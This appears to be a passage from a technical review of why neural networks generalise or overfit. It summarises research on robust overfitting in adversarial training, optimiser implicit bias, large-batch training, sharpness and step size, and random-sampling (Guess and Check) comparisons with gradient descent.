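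Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error falls briefly after the first scheduled cut in step size and then rises, while robust training error keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, where the cut came at epoch 100, robust test error reached 43.2% shortly afterwards and ended at 51.4%. It rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on photographs of house numbers, from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet, where the attack's limit was 4 out of 255.

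Robust error rose after the step size was cut, so Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules. The curves became smoother, but robust error still rose, and its lowest point was higher than with a sudden cut. Wider networks had lower robust error at the best epoch and at the end, but the error at the end was still much higher than at the best epoch.

They then tried standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet18, tuning each one.

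| Remedy, CIFAR10 | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using 1,000 held-out photographs | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hiding part of each photograph) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of photographs and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
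| 500,000 extra photographs, labelled by another network | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, the final figure is the error of the network selected using the held-out photographs. None of the other remedies, when trained to the end, did better than early stopping. Only the extra photographs combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement, although the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. Early stopping also explained much of the apparent progress in the field. With the same architecture and attack, ordinary adversarial training stopped at its best epoch had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method. Both figures are somewhat too low because the best epoch was chosen on the test set.

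The photographs in these experiments had their ordinary labels, so it is less obvious what noise the networks were fitting. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the attacks create it. An altered photograph of a cat may look less like a cat, but it is still labelled "cat" with full certainty. This mismatch acts like label noise, and correcting the labels with the model's own probabilities reduced the overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is severe with large attack limits but slight with a limit of 2 out of 255. That fits the label-noise explanation, since smaller changes should leave the labels more accurate. The paper, however, attributes the effect to features that several classes share.

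Ordinary label noise also harms robustness to adversarial attacks more than it harms accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports experiments on handwritten digits in which error under attack rose sharply as networks fitted more wrong labels, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Overfitting that barely raises ordinary test error can therefore still leave a network vulnerable to attack.

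More recent papers differ on whether to change the training path or the objective. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the weights only partly relieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the objective. In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the same loss that the network minimises. The paper proposes an attack that instead pushes each photograph as far as possible towards a wrong class, and robust overfitting disappeared in the paper's tests. If the result holds more widely, it would favour the failure view, which counts a badly chosen objective among the causes of overfitting.

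The amount of data also matters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in a short survey that learning to resist attacks can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. In the experiments by Rice and colleagues, the extra photographs lowered the best robust error by 6.5 percentage points, far more than any change to the schedule or penalties did.

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large networks have infinitely many solutions that fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. The proof requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitable limit on the attacks. It constructs these solutions directly, so it doesn't show that any training method would find them. Shi and colleagues also concluded that some gap in robustness between training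 data and new data is inevitable. A better training path might therefore prevent the late rise in robust error, but it could not close that gap completely.

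## How starting weights and optimisers select a minimum

The clearest evidence for the view that overfitting is a product of the training path comes from networks that share an architecture and fit the same training data equally well, but perform differently on new data. The difference can only come from the starting weights or how the optimiser changed them.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, x = (1, 0) with target 1. The loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², so the model fits the example perfectly when w₁ = 1, whatever w₂ is. The slope of the loss along w₂ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves w₂ where it started. As in the earlier linear examples, the excess error is the squared distance between the final weights and the true ones.

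| Starting weights | Final weights | Excess error if the true weights are (1, 0) | Excess error if the true weights are (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 9 | 0 |

Starting at zero gives a good model only if the true second weight is small. The example contains no information about that weight, so a start that suits one target is bad for another. A small penalty on the weights, 0.005·(w₁² + w₂²), would make every run end at about (0.99, 0), wherever it started. If the true weights were (1, 3), every run would then have an excess error of about 9.

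The same holds for any linear regression with more weights than examples. If training converges, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights, whatever the step size or batch size. An optimiser's tendency to reach one perfect fit instead of another is called its implicit bias. In a neural network, the slope along each weight also depends on the other weights, so the step size, the batch size and the type of optimiser can all affect where training ends.

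### Poor minima found by sabotage

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, deliberately searched for minima that fit the training data and fail on new data. They "poisoned" the loss with a second set of correctly labelled examples from the same source, which the network had to get wrong:

loss = (1 − β)·(average of −log p on the training data) + β·(average of −log(1 − p) on the poison data)

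Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and β sets the strength of the poison. A large enough network can bring both parts close to zero. An ordinary ResNet-18 and a poisoned one started from the same weights and were trained on photographs of house numbers. Both classified every training example correctly, but the ordinary network scored 97.1% on test photographs and the poisoned one 28.2%.

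Huang and colleagues also looked for poor minima near the path of an ordinary run. On a simple task with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, they saved the weights every ten epochs and started poisoned training from each saved setting. They found a poor minimum near every one. These minima had almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for the ordinary run. The results don't show how much of the space of weights such minima fill.

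Poisoned training uses information that ordinary training doesn't have. In the house-number experiment, Huang and colleagues took the poisoning examples from 531,000 extra labelled photographs. The experiment therefore shows that there are solutions close to the usual training path that fit the training data perfectly but generalise very badly, but not that ordinary training would reach one.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced poor minima by first training networks on random labels. They copied each training picture several times, blanked out some pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised them. They then trained from the resulting weights on the original pictures with the true labels, using no extra photographs and no poisoned loss. They compared these networks with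 others that started from ordinary random weights.

The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet18 on CIFAR10. Momentum adds a share of the previous step to each new one, and augmentation means random cropping and flipping. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Ordinary random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
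| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, changing only the starting weights changed test accuracy by almost 29 percentage points. Across four architectures and four datasets, the loss of accuracy reached 40 points on CIFAR-100. The same data and optimiser gave a much better network from an ordinary start, so a poor test score in these cases didn't show that the data were inadequate.

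Weight decay, augmentation and momentum also repaired the damage easily. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had recognised, because it steers training away from bad regions long before the network fits its data. Weight decay and augmentation change the objective, so their effect fits both the failure view and the path view. But momentum removed nearly the whole gap by itself without changing the objective, so that part of the recovery came from the training path.

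Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved after the switch to true labels, relative to the length of the final weight vector. Under plain SGD the distance was 0.21, so the network made only a small correction to a bad solution. With all three additions it was 12.4. The memorising network's weight vector must therefore have been at least 11 times as long as the final one, so the network left the bad solution mostly by shrinking its weights.

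### Poor minima reached by ordinary training

Nobody trains on random labels first in practice, so the size of the effect from ordinary random starts matters more. In the same table, plain SGD scored 84.8% from such starts and SGD with momentum scored 89.2%. Both used the same data, loss and schedule of step sizes, and both networks fitted every training picture. Adding momentum therefore raised the score by 4.4 percentage points. Repeated runs with one optimiser differed by only about 0.2 points, so the choice of random start mattered little.

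Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, raised the possibility that "improved" training algorithms would find worse solutions. They used a task whose lowest possible training error they knew. Backpropagation, by which they meant ordinary gradient descent, usually failed to reach it. Networks larger than the task might seem to need had lower error on both the training data and new data. The networks' fits were often smoother than polynomial fits.

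In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles first took noisy samples of a sine wave at 21 points. A polynomial of degree 20 fitted the samples well but swung badly between them, while a network with 151 weights, trained for 100,000 updates, stayed smooth. They then took 5 noisy samples from the left half of a curve, where it varies slowly, and 15 from the right half, where it varies three times as fast. Networks trained by backpropagation fitted both halves without significant overfitting.

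Conjugate gradient is a faster method that uses earlier steps to choose each new direction. In ten trials of each method, it reached a lower training error than backpropagation but overfitted significantly, often in the slowly varying half. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to weight size. Backpropagation starts with small weights and needs many updates to make them large, so it produces smooth functions first, and it typically ended with smaller weights than conjugate gradient did.

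The comparison between conjugate gradient and backpropagation is less direct evidence for the path view than the momentum result, because the two methods did not fit the data equally well. Some of the harm may have come from conjugate gradient fitting the noise more closely, and backpropagation might have done the same with enough time.

Experiments with warm starts come closer to comparing networks that fit the training data equally well. A warm start continues training from existing weights when new data arrive, instead of starting again from random ones. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks to convergence on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on all of it from the start. They used the ordinary labels throughout. In their main illustration, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, both procedures reached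 the highest possible training accuracy.

| Data, model and optimiser | Accuracy on held-out data, fresh start | Accuracy on held-out data, warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, ResNet18, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR10, logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

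The warm start lowered the ResNets' test accuracy by up to 6.4 percentage points. It hardly affected logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss has no poor local minima, which suggests that the shape of a network's loss is part of the cause. Even a few epochs of initial training on half the dataset were enough to reduce the network's final accuracy.

Ash and Adams also added CIFAR-10 images to the training set 1,000 at a time and retrained after each addition. As the data accumulated, the warm-started network fell further behind one retrained from random weights. If overfitting is a failure to generalise, more data should have corrected a bad solution. But each addition also involved another warm start, so the growing gap may partly reflect repeated damage.

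To look for a remedy, they tried every combination of four batch sizes and three step sizes in both stages of training. Some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so the second stage had in effect erased the first. Weight penalties and adversarial training helped but did not close the gap.

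Ash and Adams found a simpler remedy that worked in several important cases. Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. Shrinking the weights mostly preserves the network's answers and evens out the gradients, which in an ordinary warm start are much larger for unfamiliar examples than for familiar ones. The network then generalised about as well as one trained from scratch and still learned faster.

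These experiments used a very small step size and no augmentation, which partly explains the low accuracies. The choice of optimiser made a larger difference than the warm start. From a fresh start on CIFAR10, SGD scored 56.2% and Adam 78.0% at the same nominal step size of 0.001. That step size is poor for SGD, so these scores are little guide to how the two methods compare when each is well tuned. In the clothing experiment by Zhang and Louis, SGD and Adam led to similar test errors.

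### The large-batch dispute

Large batches let developers spread each update over many processors, but networks trained with them often did worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They trained six networks with Adam, five times each, until the loss stopped improving.

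Small batches gave better test accuracy than large batches on all six networks. The difference ranged from 0.2 points on handwritten digits to 5.3 points on CIFAR-100, where a deep convolutional network scored 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. In five of the six networks, training accuracy differed by less than half a point between the two batch sizes. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline, so early stopping would not have helped.

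Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to sharp minima, around which the training loss rises steeply. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. In the larger of two boxes they tried, the loss of the CIFAR-100 network could rise by about 0.13 after small-batch training and about 4.2 after large-batch training. They proposed that the random variation between small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and that large batches vary too little to do this.

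Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued in *Train longer, generalize better* that large-batch networks received too few updates to move far enough from their starting weights to find wide minima. On CIFAR10, an epoch contains about 391 updates with a batch size of 128 but only about 12 with a batch size of 4,096, so a large-batch network trained for the same number of epochs gets about one thirty-second as many updates. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grew logarithmically with the number of updates.

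They first multiplied the step size by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, about 5.7 for this pair, which keeps the random variation of each update the same. Next they changed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the batch, to use groups of 128 examples. Finally they trained for enough epochs to match the number of updates in small-batch training.

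| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | With larger steps | With normalisation in small groups | With equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44, CIFAR10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

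The percentages are validation accuracy, and each column includes the changes from the columns before it. The two shallow networks are designs that Keskar and colleagues had used. With all three changes, the large-batch networks matched or beat the small-batch ones, except for the wide ResNet, which scored 0.13 points lower.

Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that more training could still help. Long periods at a high step size could improve the final network even while validation error stayed flat, though the benefit appeared only after they reduced the step size. A flat curve was therefore poor evidence that further training would not help.

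In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch. They used augmentation and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training method | Epochs | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
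| Full batch, longer training and new step sizes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also penalising gradients, with larger steps | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The full-batch network was initially 20 points less accurate than the network trained with SGD, but it had also fitted its training data poorly, so this gap is not a fair measure of implicit bias. Limiting the gradients stabilised training and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. Accuracy was then 1.85 points lower than with SGD, which is a better estimate of what SGD's bias contributed.

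Geiping and colleagues closed the remaining gap by writing that bias into the loss. Earlier mathematical work had shown that SGD with step size τ behaves approximately as if it were minimising

training loss + (τ/4)·(average squared length of the gradient, taken over the small batches)

At any minimum, the gradient over the whole dataset is zero, but the gradients of separate batches may be large and cancel out. The penalty favours minima where the batch gradients are all small. Adding it to SGD, which already has this bias, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the penalty replaced an effect of SGD, rather than just improving any network it was added to.

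These results refute the claim that large batches must generalise worse. They also suggest that the number of updates doesn't fully explain the original gap, since the full-batch network matched SGD with about one thirty-ninth as many. That gap was real, but it came from using large batches with settings tuned for small ones. The 2021 survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* describes a similar result on ImageNet, where gradually increasing the step size at the start of training allowed batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy.

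Retuning can require impractically long training, and it does not always work. The full-batch network needed ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, and Geiping and colleagues cite several studies in which a gap remained after extensive searches for better settings.

In this dispute, better training procedures recovered the lost accuracy from the same photographs, which supports the path view. But the final step for the full-batch network was a change of objective, so the two views can describe one effect in different terms. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures this equivalence by comparing the actual changes in the weights with those the loss alone would produce, then estimating a penalty that accounts for the difference. For early stopping in linear regression, the method recovers the squared-weight penalty that theory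 predicts. It can also be applied to networks too complicated for exact analysis, though a close match between gradients doesn't guarantee that training with the penalty would reproduce the original network.

The link between large batches and sharp minima still motivates recent work, but the focus has shifted towards step size. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) studies how step size can lead gradient descent to flatter minima that fit the training data perfectly, without any randomness from batches. It also reviews evidence that even the first step can affect which features a network learns, and that optimisers that adjust the step for each weight can generalise worse if they enter flat regions too early. Batch size is one of several settings that affect which minimum training reaches, so changing it without retuning the others is a poor test of its effect.

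### Step size and sharpness

The step size limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum, along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 1.5, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance, while at 2.5 the distance grows by half with each step. Training can therefore settle only where the largest curvature, usually called the sharpness, is at most 2/η. In practice, sharpness often rises during training until it hovers around this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability.

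Sharpness alone is a poor guide to a model's predictions. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. Any pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, and the sharpness there is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 4, so it can settle at the first pair but not the second, although both give the same output for every input. Hoffer and colleagues mention this objection, and to avoid it, Huang and colleagues rescaled the weights before comparing sharpness.

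A stable minimum must nevertheless represent a fairly smooth function in some networks. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved this for two-layer networks with a single input number. Each hidden neuron is a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the network draws a line made of straight pieces. If the inputs lie between −X and X, with X at least 1, any solution that is stable at step size η satisfies

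weighted sum of slope changes ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + X·√(2 × training loss)

The sum includes every bend in the line, weighted most heavily in the middle of the data and less towards the ends. A perfect fit has zero training loss, so a step size of 0.1 limits the sum to 9.5, however many neurons the network has.

Fitting noise breaks this limit unless the steps are very small. Suppose n evenly spaced points have labels of pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring points are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so the line between them has a slope of about σn. The slope changes at nearly every point, and the changes add up to about σn². A perfect fit is therefore stable only if the step size is at most of order 1/n², so ten times as much data would require steps a hundred times smaller.

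Qiao and colleagues also proved that, away from the ends of the input range, the generalisation gap of stable solutions shrinks to zero as data accumulate. If training brings the error below the noise level, these solutions estimate the true function at close to the best possible rate. In their experiments, error fell as step size grew, then rose when very large steps forced the fitted line to be too straight to follow the true function.

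This result supports the path view differently from the comparisons at equal fit. The step size is not part of the objective, but it can keep a network from minimising the objective on noisy data. The gain comes from leaving some of the noise unfitted.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. The gap still goes to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d + 1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 1,450 times as much in 20. For solutions that minimise a loss with weight decay, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as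 much data in any dimension.

A network can overfit while staying below the sharpness limit because some neurons respond to only a few examples. Curvature is averaged over the training set, so a neuron that is active on very few examples adds little to it, even if its weights are large. In a high-dimensional ball, there are many directions in which a neuron can isolate a few points near the edge, and the network can use such neurons to fit the noise in those points.

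Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of 10 inputs. With a large step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the average squared error against the true function was about 1.105, slightly more than the noise variance of 1. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was about 0.055. They changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, but the first network overfitted despite the large step size.

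The problem may be less severe for real data than the number of input variables suggests. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the data points lie in m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the guarantee depends on m and not on the total number of input variables. But if all the data points lie on the surface of a sphere, a network can fit every label and still be stable. A setting that protects against overfitting on one dataset can therefore give no protection on another, even with the same network and optimiser.

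Flatness may also affect how fast a network finds a good solution, but not whether it finds one. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs a small ReLU network in which a solution that memorises each example separately can be exactly as flat, by one standard measure, as a solution that generalises. The two differ in the size of their weights, which are smaller in the generalising solution. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, can make the memorising solution unstable where ordinary gradient descent would stay, so it could speed up the move to a generalising solution.

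## Random sampling of weights compared with gradient descent

To test how well a network generalises without an optimiser, researchers draw weights at random, discard every draw that gets a training example wrong, and test the networks that remain. Comparing gradient descent with its variants cannot replace this test, because they all follow the slope of a loss. If the randomly drawn networks generalise as well as trained ones, the training path matters little, and a poor test score must come mostly from the data and the architecture. If they do worse, gradient descent is finding solutions that generalise better than a typical perfect fit to the training data.

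Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this procedure Guess and Check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* and used it to argue for the volume hypothesis. The volume of a group of solutions is the probability that a successful draw falls in it, given a chosen distribution for the draws, such as every weight uniform between −1 and 1. If the hypothesis is right, most successful draws generalise well.

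Guess and Check is feasible only for tiny datasets. A rule that assigns one of two classes by coin toss has a 1 in 2^n chance of labelling n examples correctly. It needs about 65,000 tries on average for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, 30 examples would take 10^30 tries. Many random networks give nearly every input the same label, so they don't behave exactly like coin tosses, but the number of tries needed also grows exponentially.

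### Sixteen handwritten digits

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of picture from CIFAR10 or from MNIST (handwritten digits), with between 2 and 32 training images. The randomly drawn networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

On larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other methods that need no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping the improvements. Networks trained this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But Chiang acknowledged in slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves its weights step by step also follows a training path.

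In their comparison of SGD with Guess and Check, Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size, recalculated the training loss, and compared only networks with similar losses. Without this matching, according to the slides, SGD would do "much much better", because most of the randomly drawn networks had higher losses.

Rescaling the weights removes the effect of their size on the loss, but then comparing only networks with equal losses is harder to justify. A low loss after rescaling generally means a wide margin between the classes, and gradient descent may contribute by widening that margin. If so, matching the losses would remove its contribution from the comparison.

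Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a more basic problem with the starting weights. In one test, they used 16 images of zeros and sevens and collected 2,000 networks by each method, all with perfect training accuracy. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that gives larger layers smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check did not improve.

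Starting weights between −1 and 1 are so large that the network is already very confident when it first classifies every training image correctly. The loss and its gradient are then close to zero, so SGD almost stops. With smaller starting weights, the loss is still substantial at that point, and SGD goes on to widen the margin. Guess and Check is unaffected because the network's predicted classes don't depend on the scale of its weights.

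Changing the starting scale therefore raised SGD's test accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, although SGD fitted the same 16 training images perfectly both times. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from weights that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted the data. SGD improved almost all of them, and the resulting networks were about as good as those from ordinary random starts.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks, using up to 32 digits or 24 CIFAR10 photographs. Widening the networks improved SGD but left Guess and Check about the same, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed about the same. They attribute the harm from added depth to the architecture, since it appeared even without training.

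Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks improve Guess and Check too, but that result depends on how one rescales the loss. Peleg and Hein divided each network's output by an estimate of how fast it can change with the input. At a fixed loss on this scale, the randomly drawn networks got worse with width. Their main comparisons use plain test accuracy, which is better evidence because it avoids the choice of scale.

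These results support one premise of the path view, that the choice among perfect fits matters. But they don't show that a trained network with a poor test score could have done better, because a training path that beats a typical random draw may already be the best one available.

### Proofs about width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the same question in a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover an unknown matrix, a grid of numbers, from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The learner represents its answer as a product of d matrices,

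W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁

which is a network of depth d without nonlinear neurons. (Some of the results also allow nonlinear functions between the matrices.) The inner matrices have width k. The test loss is the average squared error on weighted sums that the training measurements leave open.

In the experiments, the unknown matrix had five rows and five columns, and the learner received 15 measurements, which left 10 of the 25 dimensions undetermined. But the matrix had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers were enough to describe it. The measurements can therefore be sufficient for a learner biased toward low rank.

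Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess and Check loses this preference as the width grows. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the measured sums gives no information about the other sums. Similarly, the training example in the two-weight model gave no information about the second weight because it did not depend on that weight. In the limit, Guess and Check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, its advantage over such a draw is at most of order 1/√k.

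An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from a small random start generalises well on this task when the product has two matrices, the measurements are suitable and there is no nonlinear function. Together, the two theorems prove that Guess and Check is worse than gradient descent in this case, which Alexander and colleagues believe is the first such proof.

Greater depth, by contrast, helps random sampling generalise. A product of many random Gaussian matrices is close to rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, nearly every random product that fits the measurements is close to it. The probability of a poor result is at most of order 1/d, where d is the depth, so a deep enough network doesn't need gradient descent to generalise in this case.

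This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, whose deeper networks did worse, but depth may have affected the random functions differently in the two cases. Depth makes them simpler in the matrix model. In the image networks, it made random weights less likely to fit the training data, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign of more complex functions.

The width theorem requires a symmetry that ReLU networks lack, and the depth theorem covers only linear products and rank-one targets. In both theorems, a draw fits the data once its training loss is below a set threshold. Alexander and colleagues note that the width theorem doesn't rule out good results from Guess and Check if the threshold becomes strict enough at each width.

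### Typical solutions on larger datasets

On larger datasets, researchers can estimate what Guess and Check would find without running it. They use methods from physics to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training and test scores. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among weights with zero training error, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it increased with the network's depth.

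*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks, with training sets of 40 spiral points, 730 houses, 250 handwritten digits and 2,500 CIFAR10 photographs. On the digits, a network with 362 weights typically scored about 76% when chosen by volume and about 68% after SGD. The advantage faded in a network of width 1,000. The abstract of the published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), also describes the advantage as more pronounced in narrower networks.

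Yang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why networks generalise. It supports the volume hypothesis but also, unexpectedly, gives the path view some support. If a typical perfect fit to the 250 digits scores 76% and the one SGD finds scores 68%, the eight-point gap is due to SGD and not to the data.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found a difference between sampled and trained networks that ordinary test accuracy may not show. After memorising new, noisy data, networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on modular arithmetic. Networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%, although they had generalised well before memorising the noisy data.

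### Counting binary networks

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested whether differences in training set size explain why earlier experiments disagreed. They simplified the problem by allowing each weight only two values, −1 and +1. Their base network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks. They wanted to count how many of these classify A training images and Q test images correctly, a number they call g(A,Q).

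The estimate of g comes from the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy level. The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible networks, starting with the same estimate of g for every pair of scores.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and find the new pair of scores.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
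3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
4. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and reset the count of visits.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that one pair of scores is 100 times as common as another. It accepts every proposed move from the common pair to the rare one, but only 1% of proposed moves back. Without this correction, the walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common networks. If the estimates are right, the walk visits every pair equally often. Pakman and colleagues stopped once 17 successive square roots had brought f almost exactly to 1.

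They then found the most common test accuracy among networks that classified every training image correctly. The number of these networks falls so steeply above and below that accuracy that one chosen at random would almost certainly score close to it. The procedure uses test labels to count networks, so it measures what random sampling would achieve but could not be used for training.

For comparison, they trained the same architectures with BinaryConnect, which adapts gradient-based training to two-valued weights. The table gives results for the base network on MNIST, with every training image in each batch.

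| Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Lead, percentage points | Random fit's error divided by gradient descent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Gradient descent's lead in accuracy does shrink by more than half as data are added, but part of this is unavoidable as both methods approach 100%. The typical random fit also gets worse relative to gradient descent, making 1.7 times as many mistakes with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

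They ran the same test on a network with an extra convolutional layer and on one with a layer twice as wide, then repeated all three tests on pictures of clothing.

| Data | Network | Lead with 30 images | With 300 | With 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Digits | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Clothing | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Clothing | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
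| Clothing | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Gradient descent's lead shrank between 30 and 600 images in every case, though not always steadily. For the deeper network on digits, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images, but accuracies varied enough between runs that this could be chance. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches instead, three of the six leads grew over the same range, by at most 1.1 points. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of errors fell for all three networks on clothing but rose for all three on digits. The evidence that random sampling catches up is therefore stronger for clothing than for digits.

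Random sampling did not fully catch up with gradient descent in any comparison. Even with 600 images, it was between 5.4 and 13.5 points behind. Those images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, and extending the method to the full set would be difficult because the slowest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

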